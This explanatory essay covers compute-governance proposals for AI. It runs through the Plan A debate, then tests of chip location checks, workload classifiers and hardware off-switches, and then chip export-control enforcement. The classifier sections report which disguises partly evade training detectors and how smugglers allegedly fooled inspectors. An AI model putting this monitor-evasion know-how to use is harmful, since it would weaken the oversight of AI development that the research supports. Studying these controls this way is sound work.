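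The retention promise has another weakness. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has elaborate arrangements to stop a country from leaving but almost none to stop either government from taking the private share. One commenter there generalises the point, arguing that the governments running any plan that spreads power widely will prefer an otherwise identical plan in which they keep the power. Semafor, reporting on the launch, made a similar complaint more gently, saying the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders put politics and greed aside.

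Replying to the critique, one Plan A author said the plan would still work without the ban on open weights and with a much larger private share. This is a big concession, since it gives up the two parts that most expose ordinary users. In the comments under Zvi's post, a member of the team estimates a 10 per cent chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The figure isn't higher partly because monitoring of inference would make it hard for cheats to use legal AI models in their research. More private use, however, would presumably leave more room for cheating, and nobody has published an estimate of how much.

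### Who gets to press the button

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks that how much a device that can stop most of the world's AI would concentrate power depends on how it works. In remarks that Zvi reprints, he distinguishes between a button that lets a government cut off people it dislikes while keeping its own access, and one that sends everybody into a "global compute winter". The second kind is much less useful to a tyrant, and Plan A has the second kind, if it works as described.

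The plan could still go badly wrong. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it has no procedure for deciding when to use it. In the scenario, the two countries disagree in 2031 over a new training method, and the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. Nuclear deterrence also lacks a neutral judge, but radar can detect a launch, and both sides know what one looks like. With AI, the warning would come from a panel of experts who can't agree on whether there is any danger. A country whose economy depended less on AI might also gain by pressing the button, since its rival would lose more.

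The author replied that muddling through case by case, with far more information than governments have now, would still be an improvement, and that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but the same team member who gave the 10 per cent figure puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by 2040 at about 50 per cent. The taps and registers would still be there when the deal ended, so the plan's risks to freedom include leaving them with two suspicious governments that no longer have any obligations to each other.

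### Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander distinguishes between the direct and indirect harms of a ban. A ban on cocaine directly harms people who enjoy it. Indirectly, it has led to Mexican cartels, no-knock police raids, stop-and-frisk searches and sniffer dogs at airports. He says people who talk about a surveillance state must mean the indirect harms, and he sees no reason why more paperwork for chip factories should produce them.

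His model is how the United States regulates addictive medicines such as the sedative Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also prove that they are secure. Every sale goes into a database that any doctor in the state can consult. The system greatly annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes crippling shortages, yet a month of Xanax costs about $14 and nobody thinks the system has turned America into a panopticon. Chips should be easier to regulate, because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them.

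He estimates that the direct cost would add perhaps a few per cent to the price of AI chips, but admits that he doesn't know. By his figures, the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year, so a 3 per cent increase would delay buyers by about a month. He estimates that the overall burden would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. This estimate deserves little weight because it blends his own guess (from the 40th to the 75th), a chip expert's (from the 20th to the 95th) and one from an AI model, Claude Fable (from the 60th to the 97th).

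The comparison works well for the factories and the large data centres. The war on drugs became so intrusive largely because millions of people wanted drugs and could hide them in a pocket. Large clusters are conspicuous, and a few companies own most of the world's AI compute, so inspectors don't need to search anyone's home.

The comparison holds less well for the prescription database, which is itself surveillance of individuals, nearly all of them under no suspicion. Alexander says that most people who weren't Xanax factories "weren't affected in any way", but he also describes patients who miss their pills because of problems with the forms. People may well think the database is worth having, but it shows that a rule aimed at factories can end up recording customers, which is what critics say will happen with chips. A record of everything someone asks an AI would also reveal much more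 about them than a record of their sedatives.

The price estimate is also too narrow. Drug regulators let factories make Xanax, within limits, for whoever has a prescription, while Plan A caps computing itself. Krier objects partly on economic grounds, saying the plan would cap the world's compute and robots and create profits from artificial scarcity. The plan's defenders see its tradable permits as the most market-friendly way to impose a cap, and they may be right. But a cap that makes a difference must leave some buyers without chips they would have paid for, and that loss could be far larger than the cost of the paperwork. The authors accept it because they think the alternative is a good chance of everyone dying.

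Alexander also argues that surveillance already exists, giving the example that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich. He says the Trump administration imposed bank-style customer checks and outside testing of chips in January 2026, as part of a policy for selling certain chips to China, and that the people now alarmed by Plan A said nothing. One of his readers answered that existing surveillance is "a bad thing!" Alexander's argument fairly challenges the critics' consistency, but it doesn't make additional surveillance harmless.

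### Phones, laptops and the computer under the desk

Nobody would need a licence for a laptop under Plan A. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one. Linking many small chips works badly because they spend so long waiting for each other and for memory. When Alexander wrote, the largest successful training run across separate sites had reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips.

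A determined cheat might try to make up for this by using a huge number of devices. By the plan's estimate, which Alexander repeats, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Several billion are in use, so that means hundreds of millions of devices. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government attempting this, but not in secret.

A problem arises if the world makes many more devices. If the stock doubled, the share needed would fall to between 2.5 and 5 per cent, which would still be very hard to hide. The authors prefer to act early. If output seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, they would have governments cap it and let firms trade permits, have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or do both. Alexander expects a temporary tax at worst. He estimates that the doubling would come in the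 mid-2030s at current growth rates, and suggests that the measure might be unnecessary without an economic explosion.

But the authors predict explosive economic growth. Krier objects to the forecast of 50 per cent growth in real GDP in 2032, and the rebuttal maintains that explosive growth will come soon. On the plan's own assumptions, then, limits on consumer hardware are fairly likely. People who doubt the boom have little reason to worry about such limits, though most of them don't want the plan anyway.

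Astral Codex Ten's readers also pointed out that some computers fall between the laptop and the data centre. One reader built a home computer in 2016 from old server parts, which were cheap for their power, and expects to do the same with today's AI chips once companies discard them. The same reader dreads chips with built-in locks that restrict what their owners can compute. Others noted that AI and computer graphics both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so a chip built for one can do the other to some extent. If regulators set a limit, manufacturers will sell a chip just below it, developers will buy that chip, and regulators will change the limit.

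Defenders in the same thread replied that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time. American food inspectors, for example, object to apple butter once it averages four rodent hairs per 100 grams, and enforcing that limit doesn't require a dictatorship. They also said the gap between graphics cards and AI chips is large and visible in the specifications. One had looked into renting out his gaming card for AI training and found it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the electricity would cost.

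For now, defenders of the limits have the stronger argument. Critics have the stronger one if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of circulation permanently, because ordinary hardware keeps improving and would eventually be powerful enough to provide it. The comparison with food inspection is also imperfect, since nobody gains much by getting rodent hairs past inspectors, whereas a chip just below the threshold could be worth billions.

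### The end of new open-weight models

Alexander calls the ban on new open-weight models a real loss of freedom, but gives reasons to think it a small one. The latest open models cost over $100 million to train, and if the models of 2030 cost $10 billion, companies may stop giving them away. Governments are already uneasy about releasing models that are good at hacking, as the temporary American ban on Claude Fable showed. Nobody can add safeguards to a file that strangers have already downloaded. Enforcing the ban wouldn't involve checking anyone's computer, because new open models would stop appearing.

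He expects open weights to depend on a few Chinese companies. That now looks less certain, as the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13* reports that Meta and Nvidia released open-weight models a day apart. The foundation values such models because people can run them privately under any government. That is why they matter to a dissident, who can't get the same benefit from a published algorithm if using it takes a data centre.

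Yet a published algorithm is what Plan A offers instead. Companies would keep their weights and publish their research, so that any firm with enough compute could build a comparable model. The authors predict about ten companies by 2035 with at least a quarter of the leader's compute, in three to six countries. The rebuttal adds that outsiders can audit code and training data more easily than weights, and that stripping the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing than training a new one from a recipe. (One of the authors later conceded in the comments that most of the training data would sit in a closed database, where only AI models could audit it in full.)

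This would do a good deal to stop one company from dominating the rest, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to ask a question privately. Combined with monitoring of inference, the ban would leave people a choice between old models at home and new ones on monitored machines. Taken alone, the ban has nothing to do with surveillance, as Alexander says, but it removes the easiest way to avoid surveillance. He worries that a less idealistic government would pass the ban without the duty to publish.

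### Resilience instead of restriction

Some critics reject the whole approach of keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call this approach non-proliferation and argue against it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say that criminals will ignore licensing rules and that watching data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to keep the restrictions working. They also say that a world with only a few approved models would be brittle, because one flaw could affect everything built on them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of the case in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail and would concentrate power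 in whoever had full access to them.

A simple calculation supports the point about harshness. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^23 in a little over six years, and the hardware for a 90-day run would shrink from 32,000 H100s to 32. A government that wanted to deny people that ability would have to inspect a few giant buildings at first, and eventually university basements. For this reason, Plan A also proposes slowing the discovery of better algorithms. That would mean banning some lines of research, which is a serious restriction in its own right.

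Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient by putting defences where attacks land. A model can't distinguish a fraudster's request for a marketing email from a legitimate one, but an email provider can scan for scams whether a person or an AI wrote them. Buterin's longer list of defences includes mathematically verified software, secure and open hardware, pandemic protection, and secure food supplies. He favours them because they are worth having whether or not superintelligence arrives.

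Zvi agrees that they are good ideas but thinks they would be hopelessly inadequate against a superintelligence. Most of the other disagreements stem from this one about what AI will become. Zvi observes that most people who equate limits on compute with dictatorship don't expect superintelligence soon, and says that anyone who doesn't expect it soon should oppose Plan A. But in the comments on the rebuttal, one sceptic of the plan's proposals explains that some of the reasons for scepticism depend on believing in superintelligence, because a state that controls something so powerful is more frightening than one that controls a much weaker AI.

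Resilience may not be enough even for dangers well short of superintelligence, because a vaccine may spread more slowly than the virus. Krier generally favours trial and error but accepts precaution for a narrow set of risks, such as biosecurity. Restriction is most useful here as a delay. If only large developers have an ability for six years, that leaves six years to build defences against it. A government that wants a delay can let its rules lapse as the hardware gets cheaper, whereas trying to make the restriction permanent leads to the harsh measures that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

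### Limits that stop short of Plan A

Sastry and colleagues, who made the standard case for governing AI through compute, also proposed five guardrails in 2024. They said regulators should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use methods that preserve privacy, and reserve controls on compute for dangers where acting afterwards would be too late. They also wanted regulators to give every control substantive and procedural safeguards against abuse, and to revisit the list of controlled hardware periodically, since next decade's desktops may be as powerful as this decade's supercomputers.

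Plan A's rules for factories and large data centres fit within these guardrails fairly easily. Its plans for consumer chips violate the first, and taps that expose plain text violate the second. The fourth is hard for everyone to satisfy. If regulators raise the threshold as chips improve, the owner of the home-built server stays unregulated, but so does anyone who wants the dangerous capabilities of a decade earlier. If they leave the threshold unchanged, the rule gradually extends to ordinary people without any legislature voting for it, though an expiry date would at least force a vote.

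Buterin proposes a compromise between the two camps, which disagree about how fast AI will change the world. They would agree now on a list of alarming events, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them happened within a set period. Sceptics could sign because they don't expect these events to happen. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, because people have ignored so many earlier red lines. Waiting for a pandemic before acting to prevent one is also dangerous, so the triggers would have to be early signs, such as a jump in novices' results in laboratory trials.

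Alexander doesn't expect anyone to adopt Plan A before 2028 or 2029, and for now he wants only low-risk, reversible steps. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published a list with several candidates. It wants American agencies to fund research on verification, invest in resilience, close gaps in the controls on chip exports, and develop ways of monitoring compute that don't depend on another country's cooperation. It also recommends building one fully verifiable data centre. The data centre looks like the most worthwhile of these steps for both sides of the argument. It would put no one under surveillance who hadn't chosen to use it, and it could show whether inspectors can confirm what the chips are doing without reading what people type.

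## What engineering tests show about monitoring chips and data centres

The Institute for Progress recommends fully verifiable data centres, which would combine several techniques. Engineers have tested some of these separately. A provider's billing records show how much computing a customer bought, signal delays show roughly where a chip is, and power readings show roughly what sort of work it is doing. None of these methods requires anyone to read the customer's data. Whether a regulator can use them to enforce a rule depends on the rule and on how many innocent customers the regulator is willing to inconvenience.

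### What compute providers already know

The least intrusive source of information is paperwork, most of which compute providers already keep. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the American government make providers check the identity of anyone buying enough computing to train a frontier model. They borrowed the idea from banking. A provider would collect the company's name, tax number, proof of incorporation and list of directors, and the date of birth, nationality and home address of its key staff and ultimate owners. It would check these against government registries, ask what the computing was for, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government.

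Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's usage into a number of operations without looking at any code. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be billed as about 69 million H100-hours. Egan and Heim wanted checks to start before a customer reached the threshold. They suggested setting the threshold near the compute used for GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train, so that only a handful of models would have reached it in 2023.

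The scheme requires nothing of nearly everyone, but it could be unpleasant for some of the people it covers. The suggested risk factors include a board with significant ties to a "country of concern", so a Chinese-born founder in California could face extra questions for reasons unrelated to what the company is building. Identity checks also don't show what a customer does with the chips. Egan and Heim admit that stated purposes are hard to verify, and that their scheme would miss smaller models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

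*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes expanding the job of compute providers to include four roles. Providers would act as securers, protecting models and data from theft, and as record keepers, storing information about how much computing each customer used. They would also act as verifiers, checking what customers tell regulators, and as enforcers, cutting off customers who break the rules. A company with all four roles would have a lot of power over its customers. The paper recommends keeping verification separate from enforcement and suggests exempting small customers from the rules.

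From interviews with six providers and from published privacy policies, Heim and colleagues worked out what providers can already see.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Who the customer is |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer can have done |
| A cluster's power use and internal network traffic | Yes | Probably whether the work is training or inference |
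| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some do | The same, in more detail |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Exactly what the customer is doing |

Billing records alone let a provider rule out a training run of 10^26 operations for almost every customer. A customer who rents 10 million H100-hours, for example, can't have completed one on those chips. Even at the H100's peak speed, about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers usually train with, 10 million hours come to only 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The records help much less with the few customers who rent enough chip-hours for such a run, because one huge training run, a hundred small ones and a busy chatbot can all use the same number of chip-hours.

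### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

A provider's records cover only its own chips. Once a manufacturer has sold a chip abroad, officials have to rely on documents, which are only as reliable as the person who filled them in, or on visits, which are expensive.

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A "landmark", meaning a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the body that writes internet standards, puts the speed of light in a typical fibre-optic cable at 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the one-way trip takes at most 5, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. In general:

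distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 50% faster, and draw a circle of 1,500 km.

The formula gives only a maximum distance, because cables don't run in straight lines, messages wait in queues, and the chip takes time to answer. A chip in the next street could take 10 milliseconds to reply over a bad connection. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one shows almost nothing about where it is. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must lie inside every landmark's circle, but the result is always a region rather than an address. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision at between 10 and 1,000 km.

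That is often good enough for export controls. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, and the Chinese mainland is farther. A chip that replies within 12 milliseconds to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur can't be in either place, even by the cautious calculation.

Delay alone shows only that some computer is near the landmark. Attestation ties the reply to a particular chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and gives the verifier the matching public key. The landmark sends a new random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature with the public key. Neither message contains anything about the chip's work. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Someone with physical access to a chip might be able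 to extract its key, so Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying GPUs by characteristics of the hardware itself. They re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs, though only in small tests.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a location test on a rented cloud machine. The researchers compared the measured delays with the machine's true location and with 11 decoy data centres elsewhere in the world. The true location passed, and they could rule out nine of the decoys but not the other two. One of the 169 servers that replied seemed to do so impossibly fast because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The researchers excluded it by looking for the position that agreed with the most measurements. A working system would need the same precaution, or very accurate records of where its reference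 servers are. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest using data about the network's infrastructure as a further check.

Cost estimates vary a lot. IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The highest annual estimate is about the price of 310 H100s.

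Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive, and customer checks as only moderately effective. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they note that the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They recommend running it continuously and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. That seems sensible, since a bad cable can also cause a slow reply.

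The loss of privacy depends on who owns the chip. A company loses little if officials know the location of its data centre to the nearest hundred kilometres. The same information about a home computer would show when its owner had moved to another city or left the country. IAPS presents the method as a way for owners to make claims that others can check, which is a fair description as long as owners can refuse. But it also mentions "region locking", where a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location, which would leave the owner little choice.

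### Telling training from other work

A regulator may know that 30,000 chips are in Malaysia without knowing what they're for. Training leaves physical traces because it takes more arithmetic than inference. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forwards and four to work backwards through it to find out how to adjust each parameter. Inference needs only the first two, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as many operations as inference, and correspondingly more energy.

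Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether such traces are enough to identify training. They did 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a powerful data-centre chip. 867 runs were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and leaving the GPU idle. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the GPUs produce anyway, including temperature, power draw, clock speed and memory use. To classify whether the GPU was training a model, they fed half a minute of readings at a time to a random forest, a program that combines the outputs of many decision trees (400 in this case).

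The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed 1.1 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else.

Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs as other work. They also tested each kind of disguise on a classifier trained without examples of it. Average accuracy in these tests was 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent including disguises based on knowledge of how the classifier worked. Those were much the hardest to detect, with detection rates between 43 and 87 per cent. But the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of training that used several GPUs in one machine, which is encouraging because a large run has to use many GPUs.

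All this assumes the readings are genuine. They come from software controlled by whoever runs the machine. A cloud provider can use them to check on a customer, but a regulator can't use them to check on the provider unless the hardware protects the readings from tampering.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models missing from its training data.

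They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, which would be very expensive on a large run. They tested a classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent, although this figure is probably too optimistic because they designed the rule with that disguise in mind. The inspector owns the probe, so the operator can't simply report false readings. But someone has to install the probe and probably guard it, and a cluster of 32,000 GPUs would need either many probes or a good way of choosing which GPUs to sample.

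Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the readings contain no code or data, but people may still be able to infer more from physical signals than whether a chip is training. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used such signals to recover models' design and parameters and to reconstruct users' text. In Gargiulo and Kulp's own tests, accuracy hardly changed when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 readings a second, so a regulator might partly reduce the risk by requiring slower probes that collect less. It would be worth testing what an eavesdropper could still recover at that rate before anyone installs thousands of these probes.

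### From the laboratory to a working data centre

Before either test, Heim and colleagues had warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in a real data centre, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A 3 per cent rate can also be too high if the provider checks many customers.

Suppose a provider uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier once on each of 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are training. It would correctly flag 99 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 303 of the other 9,900 (3.06 per cent), so three out of four alarms would be false. In the researchers' data, 97 per cent of the alarms were correct, but more than 60 per cent of those runs were training.

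Suppose the provider first checks its billing records and classifies only the jobs of its 50 largest customers. If ten of them are training, it would wrongly flag about one of the other 40 as training, which a phone call might resolve. A government might instead try to monitor all of the world's AI chips, which amounted to roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If these were 16 million actual H100s, all doing inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 490,000 of them in any half-minute. A targeted scheme could cope with this error rate, but a universal one would need a far better classifier or an enormous staff.

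Watching a job for longer before deciding would remove some errors, but it wouldn't help with a legitimate job that looks like training from start to finish. Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they are running, checking those declarations with the classifier, and following up where the result is unclear. This is less accusatory and lets unusual customers explain in advance.

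The tests were also much smaller than real workloads and more controlled, because the researchers chose and ran all the jobs themselves. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one, while a frontier training run needs tens of thousands. The results did carry over between types of chip. Each time Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on that model, accuracy on undisguised work was over 99 per cent.

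Developers also mix training with inference for ordinary reasons. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model, the model produces many answers, and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how good they are. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take most of the computing. Legislators would have to decide whether all of this computing counts towards a training threshold, because a classifier can't determine that.

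Undeclared chips are a further gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an Oxford proposal for tamper-resistant evidence of what a cluster has computed, explicitly excludes undeclared hardware. Determined evasion and training spread across many sites weaken every technique described here.

### Hardware that applies the rule itself

Monitoring gives information to someone who then has to act on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes building the rule into the hardware instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how this would work. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which would check all instructions and data going in or out. It could count operations, keep verifiable records of training, or stop the chip if the owner didn't renew its licence, a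 signed digital permit. If someone broke into the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

A chip that stops at a set number of operations could be more private than monitoring, since it doesn't have to report anything. But it gives the owner less freedom. A company accused of breaking a reporting rule can keep working while it argues its case, whereas a chip without a valid licence stops even if officials have made a mistake.

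Petrie and his colleagues suggest that licences require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. If all must agree, any one government can stop the chips by refusing, which resembles the remote halt in Plan A. A majority rule would protect owners better from a single hostile government, though not from several acting together.

The extra circuits need not take up much room. In a separate design, Petrie proposes off-switches of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Adding 10,000 of them to an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would increase its transistor count by at most 0.5 per cent. Ansari doubts that such small circuits could also include the necessary protection against physical attack.

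The bigger problem is time. Petrie and his colleagues write that they are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Plan A starts in 2029, so it would need its cruder switches for at least two years.

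Governments also need standards before they can require any of this. In his talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne, one of Petrie's co-authors, says that much of the technology for attestation and verification more or less exists, but that no law or agreement can require it until someone specifies precisely what it is.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI through hardware on a four-point scale. Some have more than one rating because they have easier and harder versions. These are the main mechanisms relevant to monitoring.

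| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Providers' usage records; rough monitoring of power use; workload classification where customers cooperate; physical inspections |
| Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research | KYC checks; location by signal delay; registers of chips; workload classification that withstands disguise |
| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip; proofs about how a developer trained a model; guarantee processors; off-switches |
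| Speculative | Training runs that can start only with cryptographic approval from several parties |

The ratings come from a literature review. In April, Ansari found no systematic test of workload classifiers against deliberate disguise, and no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. The two experiments on GPU workloads have since partly filled both gaps. The overall pattern probably still holds: a national regulator that trusts the compute providers can start now, while rival countries that want to verify a treaty would have to wait years for most of the tools they need.

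### Proving a claim without showing the data

Some rules concern the training data, which power readings can't identify. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that providers couldn't check this without seeing a customer's code or data, but that "confidential computing" might change that. The technique uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that even the chip's owner can't look into.

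A law might ban training general-purpose models on the genomes of 500 dangerous viruses. A developer might want to prove that its data include none of these genomes, but the data are a trade secret and contain medical records. The regulator wouldn't want to reveal its list either, since the list would help anyone planning an attack. The developer and regulator could proceed as follows.

1. Together they write a short program that compares two files, and both sides read every line of it.
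2. A chip loads the program into its sealed environment and signs a statement containing the program's hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes it. Both sides can now confirm that the chip is running the program they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts its training data, and the regulator encrypts its list. Each releases its key only to the sealed program.
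4. The program compares the files, outputs "no match" and a hash of the training data, and erases everything else.
5. When the developer trains the model, the chips record a hash of the data they use. The regulator checks that it is the same as the hash from the comparison.

The regulator receives only the words "no match" and a string of perhaps 64 characters. It doesn't see any medical records, and the developer doesn't see the list.

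In a hypothetical example, Ansari suggests that sealed environments could be used to prove that a developer didn't use a prohibited dataset. Both sides would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The program checking the data would also miss a slightly altered genome unless both sides had written it to look for near matches.

The last step is the hardest. According to Ansari, the H100's sealed mode doesn't cover work spread over several GPUs, and sealed environments on ordinary processors have had a long series of security flaws. Yonadav Shavit proposed another approach in 2023 that doesn't require sealing the whole training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records a hash of each. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen intervals of the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, and check whether each produces the next saved copy.

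If 1 per cent of the intervals are false, checking 30 of them has a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and checking 300 has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300). Greater certainty therefore requires exposing more of the data, at least to the neutral cluster. Shavit leaves secure and efficient versions of such protocols to future research.

### Do privacy and verification really conflict?

Ansari writes that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension", but gives no proof. The statement is true if perfect privacy means that nobody learns anything, because anyone who verifies a claim learns at least that it's true.

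A more useful standard is that the inspector learns whether the claim is true and nothing else. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that this is possible with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a proof exists for any claim that a computer could check efficiently if given the right evidence. In theory, the developer could use one to show that a file with a given hash contains no genome on a given list, while keeping the file secret. But these proofs take a lot of computing, and Shavit judged them too inefficient for large training runs. For a precise claim about a known file, the conflict between inspection and secrecy therefore comes mostly from the computing required, which better methods could reduce.

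The conflict is more serious where mathematical proofs don't apply. A proof covers only the data someone puts into it, so it can't show that the developer has no second dataset or data centre. Finding those requires a search that may extend to people who have done nothing wrong.

Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions can single out one record among a million. A regulator who could ask unlimited questions would eventually learn a great deal, even if each answer revealed little. A legal limit on the number and kind of questions could prevent this, but better cryptography wouldn't.

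Inspectors also have to specify what they are checking for. A program can check whether a file contains a particular genome, but it can't reliably check whether a company is doing anything dangerous, because nobody can list every danger in advance. An inspector told to look for any danger would want to read everything.

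## What chip export controls show about enforcing a narrow rule

Inspectors who enforce American export controls on AI chips check whether certain chips have reached anyone without the required licence, rather than looking for danger in general. The United States introduced these controls in October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on whether a government can enforce a narrow rule and whether the rule stays narrow. Enforcement has been poor, and officials and legislators have responded by demanding more information about more companies. These demands mostly haven't covered ordinary people, though one American proposal would have.

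### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants the licences. Before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS usually refuses applications for direct sales to those buyers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it considers some less powerful chips for China case by case.

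This is targeted regulation, and someone who buys a laptop never encounters it.

The government can also relax the controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

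### Who the authorities have caught

At least one case has led to a conviction. In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

Other cases are still allegations. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions two American indictments. The first, from November 2025, concerns chips that allegedly went to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In the second, from March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips in servers made by the American company Super Micro. One of the accused is Super Micro's co-founder, but prosecutors didn't charge the company. They value the servers at about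 $2.5 billion and allege that the group set up dummy servers to fool inspectors after the real ones had gone.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. At $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips.

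In October 2026, Nvidia called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has. If the 140,000 diverted chips were all H100s, they would also be less than 1 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, so the same chips could do four such runs at once. A leak that is small relative to the market can therefore defeat a rule meant to keep frontier training out of a country.

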